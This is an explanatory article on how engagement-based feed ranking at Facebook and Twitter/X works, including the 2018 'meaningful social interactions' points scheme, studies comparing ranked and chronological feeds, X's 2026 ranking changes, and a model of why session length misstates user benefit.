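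Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research showed that passively watching videos was not as good for people's well-being as interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on the site. WGBH (2018) reported that earlier changes, including some to video recommendations, had already cut total use by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes a day per daily user. Zuckerberg also had a business reason. He wrote that time spent interacting was more profitable than time spent watching, because people tolerate ads to see something they care about.

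Facebook was also worried about falling engagement, a motive that became public in 2021 when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article on the documents, reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist later wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined".

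### How the score worked

Facebook set the weights in little more than a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the form of the interaction. Facebook also predicted how many extra posts people would write if they received more likes or comments, based on experiments that had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. The weights therefore reflected both what users called meaningful and what Facebook predicted would get them to post more.

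| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz instead report 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP, but the two accounts otherwise agree. To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

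The metric counts interactions after they have happened, while a ranking system has to choose posts beforehand. It does so by predicting what each user will do. In simplified form:

score = Σ (points for interaction k) × (predicted probability of interaction k)

The real formula had thousands of other inputs. One of them, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

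Suppose Facebook shows each of two posts to 1,000 people. One is a photo of a garden, and the other demands that the town close its main street to cars. The figures are invented.

| | Points each | Garden photo | Street closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 20 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 "love" | 30 "angry" |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Total interactions | | 145 | 80 |
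| Total points | | 345 | 820 |

More people respond to the garden post, but the street closure post gets more than twice as many points. Nearly three quarters of its points come from comments, and angry comments count as much as kind ones. A one-word comment such as "Congratulations!" is too short to count as significant, but a five-word insult is long enough.

The multipliers for closeness can reverse the result. If the people arguing about the street are strangers to one another, the street post's score falls from 820 points to 246, and the garden post ranks higher, provided its own comments come from friends. If the people arguing belong to the same group, the street post keeps 410 points and still ranks first. Facebook's formula therefore discouraged arguments between strangers but still rewarded them among people who knew each other.

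### What happened to activity and to the feed

The change worked by the company's measures, as tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people watched fewer videos elsewhere on the site.

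In India, optimising for MSI reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports part of the original idea. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen, even though people were commenting more than they otherwise would have.

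### Outrage and the political parties

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured his most divisive material. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

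BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost some of it, so Peretti had a stake in the complaint. Facebook's own researchers checked it, and in November 2018 they found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation may not be due to MSI, since a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Other staff found misinformation and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and MSI directly rewarded reshares.

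In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several European countries had described the change as an incentive to post more negative content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "ultimately 'you use what works'".

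Data on public posts only partly support the Polish account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the parties' official pages for an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Much of the campaigning took place on unofficial pages that Batorski didn't cover, and nobody has named the party that reported the 80% figure.

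Researchers compared engagement with local party pages in the United States on Facebook and Twitter. Engagement with Republican pages had jumped on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. A general surge of Republican enthusiasm is therefore a less likely explanation, but the researchers couldn't determine the cause without access to the ranking system.

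In its reply to the Journal's report, Facebook said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." It pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Zuckerberg called the idea that Facebook promotes anger for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want to appear next to angry posts. These replies address a broader charge than the one Facebook's researchers had made, which was that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. That can be true even if Facebook caused few of the underlying divisions and never intended the result.

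### Zuckerberg's condition for a fix

Facebook's staff proposed weakening the parts of the formula that favoured reshares. In early tests, removing downstream MSI from posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it to other posts. According to her notes, he was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had been introduced as a proxy for meaningful contact, and this condition also made it a guardrail metric for changes to itself. Any fix that removed heated but high-scoring arguments would lower MSI and so count as harmful. An internal Facebook plan for later tests of the same idea lists MSI and sessions (the number of times people open the site) as "core growth metrics"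 to check alongside misinformation.

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

### The angry reaction

Facebook added five reaction emojis to the like button in 2016, and from 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes. Before MSI launched, an employee warned in a message quoted by the Brazilian news site Canal Meio that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, whereas a headline about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues agreed that this was possible.

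An angry face is also ambiguous, because the reader may share the author's anger or object to the post. When a user asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg suggested using the angry face. If users followed his advice, the ranking system treated their dislike of a post as a reason to show them more posts like it.

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, misinformation and posts opposing vaccines than on other political and health posts. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook changed the weight it gave to reactions. In 2018 it had cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four. Staff proposed treating anger differently from love, but managers held back because they did not want to rank human emotions. In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of all the reactions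 to 1.5 likes. Further research showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, and in autumn 2020 Facebook cut the weight of anger to zero and raised that of love to two likes.

Data scientists then found that people were seeing less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, but were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report the size of these reductions. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that showing people less of this content must reduce engagement.

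The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that press coverage of the angry face left out the other emojis. It pointed out that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, and the two had long carried equal weight, so love had about 25 times as much influence overall. With love and anger at five points each, anger would account for less than 2% of the points from likes, love and anger combined. That small share could still matter, because Facebook's researchers found that it fell mostly on a few kinds of post.

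The objection does suggest that the angry face attracted more attention than its share of the formula justified. In the invented example, giving love two points and anger none, with everything else unchanged, leaves the garden photo with 285 points and the street closure with 670. The street closure ranks higher because of its comments, which still earn 30 points each whatever their tone.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

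In 2020 Facebook tried using survey answers to rank posts. It asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be judged bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and used it to move the posts with the worst predicted ratings down the feed.

The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, quote the internal summary: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook launched it.

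Bing treats more sessions per user as a sign that people are satisfied. In Facebook's test, sessions fell when the company demoted the kind of post that users called bad for the world. One explanation is that people came back partly for those posts. They may also have enjoyed the posts while believing that others would be worse off for seeing them, since people can judge what is bad for everyone without using that judgement to decide how to spend their own next few minutes. Amartya Sen criticised economists for using a single preference ordering to represent both a person's judgements about the general good and their own choices. The model may also have mistakenly demoted posts that people had good reason to want.

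Facebook's spokesman said the company never changed News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That is compatible with the summary, which describes why Facebook rejected one version, not why it undertook the whole project. Nobody outside the company has seen how far sessions fell, so it is hard to judge what Facebook would have given up by launching the stronger version.

Independent researchers have found a similar trade-off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts at random for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads. Hiding hostile posts outright apparently reduces use of a platform somewhat, although removing the angry reaction did not measurably reduce use of Facebook.

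### Chronological feeds before the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), a team of academics and Meta researchers, tested whether switching off engagement ranking makes people less angry at their political opponents. They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the United States. For three months from late September 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

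People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less. On Facebook, the group with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the first group. According to Gizmodo, Facebook employees had already concluded in a 2018 internal presentation that ranking increased time spent but fostered worse friendships.

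On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the share of uncivil posts, which fits the internal warnings about MSI. But it also showed people more political content, and over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed removes a ranking system's demotions as well as its rewards for engagement.

None of this had a detectable effect on polarisation. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their dislike of the other party, the distance between their views on issues, or their political knowledge. Because the sample was large and the assignment random, this is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that the feed is to blame for people's politics.

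Critics have questioned whether the ranked feed that the study compared with the chronological one was typical. After the election, Facebook gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers as one of its emergency "break glass" measures. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds fell by about a quarter while such measures were in force. For part of the study, the group with the usual ranking therefore saw less untrustworthy news than it normally would have. Facebook also dropped the angry reaction from its ranking formula about a week after the study began.

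The criticism doesn't invalidate the random comparison, but it limits what we can conclude from it about the ranking Facebook used in 2018 or 2019. If the ordinary formula was more polarising than the emergency one, the study would have underestimated the benefit of switching off the ordinary formula.

The experiment also has a limit unrelated to the emergency measures. The harm that BuzzFeed and the Polish party described came from people changing what they posted. Giving some users a chronological feed doesn't change the incentives of publishers and parties, since they are still writing for everyone else. Both groups in the experiment read posts written for a ranked feed, so an A/B test on readers can't measure how ranking changes what people post.

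*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, cites systematic reviews that link social media use to more polarisation, but also to more political knowledge and participation. These correlations don't establish that social media causes any of these, since people with strong political views may use it more.

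### Meta's current ranking and the court cases

Meta now lists over 100 models that predict what a user will do with a post from a friend, group or page, whereas Facebook's feed once depended on a short table of points. The models it uses most often include predictions of whether the user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, how long they will look at it, and how many further comments it will get if they comment or share. The weight of each prediction varies from person to person, and someone who never presses "like" can still show interest by reading.

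Facebook also asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts the answer for others. Meta puts that prediction in its second group, below viewing time and interaction. An angry reaction once counted as much as five likes, but a predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's ranking.

Facebook justified the 2018 change as a way to show people more from friends and family, whose posts are now a small part of what people see. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook adds suggested posts from pages and groups that a user may not follow. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in an antitrust case and found that Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends.

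Meta has also faced claims that it put use ahead of its users' interests. In August 2026 it went on trial in Oakland in a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, which accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for young people and misleading the public about the risks (Revell, 2026, *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children*). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers before child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta has since settled with states (ABC News, 2026, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*).

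Mosseri, who announced the MSI change in 2018 and now runs Instagram, defended the app's safety record in court. ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that he objected to the weight a lawyer for the states gave to the low use of a feature that encourages young people to take breaks. Low use is hard to interpret, because teenagers may not want breaks, may not know the feature exists, or may want to stop but find a reminder isn't enough.

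## Twitter and X, where the same posts were measured both ways

People outside a company rarely see both the posts its ranking system chooses for users and what those users think of them. On Twitter, researchers could collect both by copying people's feeds with a browser extension and then surveying them about each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Americans in February 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter but before he renamed it X. Two studies published in 2026 examined whether the ranking fits people's values and whether it changes their political opinions.

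### Two feeds for each user

Participants all used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, and covered the screen while it worked so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed, which is what a reverse-chronological feed would show. They left out ads.

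A survey then showed people the posts from both feeds in random order. For each post, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how reading it made them feel. If they considered the post political, they also rated it from far left to far right, said whether it expressed out-group animosity (hostility towards the opposing political side), and reported whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

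Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts in either feed, so the chronological feed serves as a baseline for what people get by choosing whom to follow. A ranked feed could be angrier than that baseline and still show people what they want, since they may prefer the angriest posts. The question about each post tests that possibility.

### What the ranking added

The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations (SD), because the survey questions used different scales. The standard deviation describes how widely the ratings of posts in the chronological feed spread around their average:

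effect in SD = (average in ranked feed − average in chronological feed) / SD in chronological feed

If ratings of anger were normally distributed, an effect of 0.47 standard deviations (SD) would make the average post in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological one. For a yes-or-no question, the size of a standard deviation depends on how common "yes" is. If 10% of chronological posts expressed out-group animosity, the standard deviation would be √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, and an effect of 0.24 SD would raise the share to about 17%.

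| Outcome | Effect of engagement-based ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Among political posts alone, the effect on the author's anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the authors' emotions and politics from the text, with similar results. This makes it less likely that the findings come from readers mistaking disagreement for anger.

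With the ranked feed, happiness rose by 0.12 SD, but anger rose by 0.27 SD, and sadness and anxiety also rose. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, because companies use A/B tests to choose rankings that keep users coming back, and people would presumably come back to a site that cheers them up.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. In the survey, people also wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more overall, but they preferred the political posts they would have seen without the ranking to the ones it chose.

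The overall average therefore hides opposite effects. If a third of the posts in each feed were political and the answers were equally spread out for both kinds, people must have wanted the ranking's non-political choices about 0.18 SD more than the chronological feed's, since

⅓ × (−0.18) + ⅔ × 0.18 = 0.06

A company that asked users only about the feed as a whole would have learned that they slightly preferred the ranked one, but could have missed that they objected to its political posts.

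The participants were younger than American Twitter users generally, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in a 2020 election survey. Answering the same questions about roughly twenty posts may have tired them, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. Participants also had to consider every post, whereas on Twitter people scroll past many.

As in the Facebook experiment, the chronological feed contains posts by people who may be writing to do well in the ranking. Users also tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the comparison may understate the ranking's effect.

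### A feed built from people's answers

The researchers also simulated a feed that ranks posts by stated preference. They gave each post 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. If a user said yes to eight posts and was indifferent to seven, the new feed would contain all eight and two of the seven.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and had less out-group animosity. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. How readers felt about either side also didn't differ significantly between the simulated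 feed and Twitter's.

So people's answers identified posts that annoyed them, but were a poor guide to whether a post was hostile. A Democrat who doesn't want to see insults aimed at Democrats but does want to see insults aimed at Republicans is giving an honest preference. A feed built on that preference will contain fewer insults, but it won't be any fairer.

The simulated feed was limited to the twenty or so posts in the survey, half of which Twitter had selected by predicted engagement. People might welcome civil posts from political opponents, but so small a pool may have contained few of them. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile posts and avoided the increase in posts from the reader's own side. Because many posts had the same score, the researchers could remove hostile ones without overriding a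 clear preference. Nobody used either feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have stayed on the site as long.

### Values and angry replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked more broadly at what people care about in life. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and measured how important each of 19 values was to them. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes caring for others, tradition, security and protecting nature.

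An extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from the "For You" feed, which X ranks. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values the posts expressed. The researchers then used regression to estimate whether expressing a value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in For You, an effect they call amplification. Posts about security, tradition and following rules were more likely to appear, while posts about caring, dependability and nature were less likely to.

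To compare amplification with a person's own values, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n values, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose a user ranks five values in the order caring, nature, independence, tradition, security, while amplification puts them in the order tradition, independence, caring, security, nature. The squared differences in rank are 4, 9, 1, 9 and 1, which add up to 24, so ρ is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2.

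The average correlation between people's own values and those in posts by accounts they followed was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. People had evidently chosen accounts that suited them. The average correlation between their values and those X amplified was −0.150.

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
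| Amplification, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The replication, whose analysis the researchers had registered in advance, confirmed the gap between the parties. It also suggests that the ranking is misaligned mainly for Democrats, since the Republican figure was close to zero both times and changed sign.

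These correlations are weak, and they compare only the order of the values, not how strongly X amplified each one. They also leave out the posts For You shows from accounts people don't follow. A mismatch doesn't prove that people didn't want the posts, since someone who ranks caring first and security low may still want to read about a war. The survey question in Milli and colleagues' study is more relevant to how a feed ranks posts because it asked about individual posts.

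Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more inclined to reply to posts that didn't, as they would be if they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user replies angrily to a post, X predicts more replies to similar posts and so shows the user more posts like the one that angered them.

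The direct evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers matched 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people to values, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Much of the party gap could have a simpler explanation. Engagement across X favoured posts expressing values more common among Republicans, so a ranking that promoted whatever was popular would suit Republicans better even if Democrats' arguments had no effect on it. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational and that the reason for the gap remained an open question (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

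Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university where the researchers did much of the work, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' data don't support so broad a claim. Users were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with, and only Democrats were more likely to reply to content they disagreed with.

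Better evidence for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared, he wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier had access to the company's internal data and little reason to invent a flaw in the product, though he was also announcing that X had fixed it.

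### Switching the algorithm on and off

These results don't show how the ranking affects people's politics over time. In Milli and colleagues' survey, people felt worse about their political opponents straight after reading a post, but the feeling may not have lasted. On Facebook, three months with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on X without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X let people choose between the feeds, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one beforehand. The study therefore measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for those people and of switching it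 off for the rest.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No significant effect | No significant effect |
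| Well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33.4% among those who stayed and 40.9% among those who switched. The ranked feed also helped keep people on X. Of those who switched, 82.1% used the site at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who didn't. Switching made no measurable difference to people's well-being.

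To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers used an extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the ranked feed and 21.5% of the chronological feed, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological feed.

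Musk's ownership does not fully explain the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. *Rabble-rousers in the new king's court*, an audit of Twitter before it became X, attributes most of the apparent advantage of right-wing accounts to agitating content and interactions with Musk, and much less to politics itself. A ranking that promotes posts that provoke strong reactions can favour one side if that side writes more of them.

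### Why switching it off changed nothing

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, even though that half of the study had 3,759 people, three times as many as the other half. An index of all their political opinions moved by 0.02 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. In the other half, the index moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions, and the larger half would have clearly shown a reversal of that size.

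The researchers' explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of activists, and posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed too. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw the posts they cared most about.

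If this is right, the Facebook experiment could have found no effect even if ranking had influenced its participants years earlier. Removing a feature from people who have used it for years measures only what it still adds, because its past effects remain in both groups. The same applies to any holdout a company creates by removing a feature. To learn what the feature did from the start, the company has to compare new users who get it with new users who don't.

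Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. X made the ranked feed the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were older and better educated, used X more often and read more serious news there. Adjusting for those differences didn't change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

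Although the study uses the word "persistent", it didn't measure how long the new opinions lasted. The final survey took place at the end of the seven weeks, when people were still supposed to be using their assigned feeds. The researchers did directly observe that people carried on following accounts after switching the algorithm off. The effects on opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

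The evidence that ranking changes content is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes people's views. Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both compared the two feeds of the same people and found large differences. The evidence on opinions about current issues comes from one experiment, in which about 1,200 people on one platform either switched the algorithm on or stayed without it during one summer. Dislike of the other party did not change over the seven weeks, even though posts chosen by the ranking had made people feel worse about their opponents in the moment. That dislike may be too settled for a few weeks of posts to shift, or the momentary feelings may fade.

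### How X changed its ranking in 2026

X published new ranking code in January 2026, and Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, which accompanies the code, describes how a model based on Grok, the company's AI system, predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post in various ways. X combines these probabilities in a weighted sum, as Facebook did for MSI. The weights are easy to read, but the model's predictions depend on what it has learned from users' behaviour. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the code less transparent than it first appears.

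In June, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that X felt more aggressive than ever and that its algorithm encouraged this. *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports that both men agreed the ranking needed work. The article describes a text box where users could tell Grok what they wanted to see, such as "More funny content, less politics".

The following month, X moved replies from people a user follows higher up in the comments, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. According to Bier, it also gave the predicted reply a "15x boost" if the post came from a friend. To see why this could help, suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 0.5 points and a reply 5.

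| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score before | Score if a reply to a friend earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 10% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Stranger's political insult | 1% | 6% | 0.305 | 0.305 |

The photo then ranks above the insult, even though the insult's score hasn't changed. Someone with few friends on X would notice little difference, because few photos would displace the insults. In his statement, Bier wrote that the change cut ragebait by "an order of magnitude", but he didn't explain how X identified it. Epstein and colleagues collected their data almost two years before the change, so their figures can't confirm or refute his claim.

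In October, Musk announced two further changes intended to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* in Tom's Guide. By early December, the published code contained a more direct remedy. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

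X also takes points away from a post if it predicts that a user will press "not interested", which is a kind of stated preference. The penalty grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December, but it shrank slightly relative to the value of a like, and only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. A like was worth 0.5 in August, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code from that month, and 0.708 by December. One predicted "not interested" therefore cancelled about 86 predicted likes in August and about 79 in December.

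Another rule in the code, which X had not switched on, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. X calls this signal "negativity". But in Epstein and colleagues' data, reposts matched people's values better than likes or replies did, so the rule might also demote posts that people had good reason to repost.

Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), a Polish article on an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the average time Americans spend on X began to climb around July and rose by almost 40%, while time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok barely changed. The rise began at about the time X started favouring friends' posts, so reducing ragebait may not have lowered engagement. But there was no control group, the period included a football World Cup and the American midterm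 elections, and the analyst did not rule out a fault in the data.

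## Why a usage log cannot tell a satisfied user from a regretful one

Even if X had run a controlled experiment and found that people stayed 40% longer, the company would not know whether they were glad they had stayed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform can still make them worse off, because it measures their happiness by how long they stay.

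They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

### Two selves in one session

In the model, a person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share control. The reflective self considers whether the time is well spent. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe a session:

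- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the outside option, meaning what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to impulse, so that the person moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

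Users decide by reflection whether to open the app and, when an item doesn't appeal to impulse, whether to stay.

At the start of a session the person wants to be there. They see one item, then another with probability q, and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the session continues only as long as impulse keeps it going. The expected number of unwanted items is

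p + p² + … = p/(1 − p)

Unwanted items bring the reflective self nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the reflective self's gain from opening the app instead of doing something else. If that gain would be negative, the person doesn't open the app and both figures are zero.

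The table compares two changes to an app, with W = 1 and v = 2.

| | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds people's interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop using | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

An A/B test on session length would show the same 80% gain for both changes, even though one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by four fifths.

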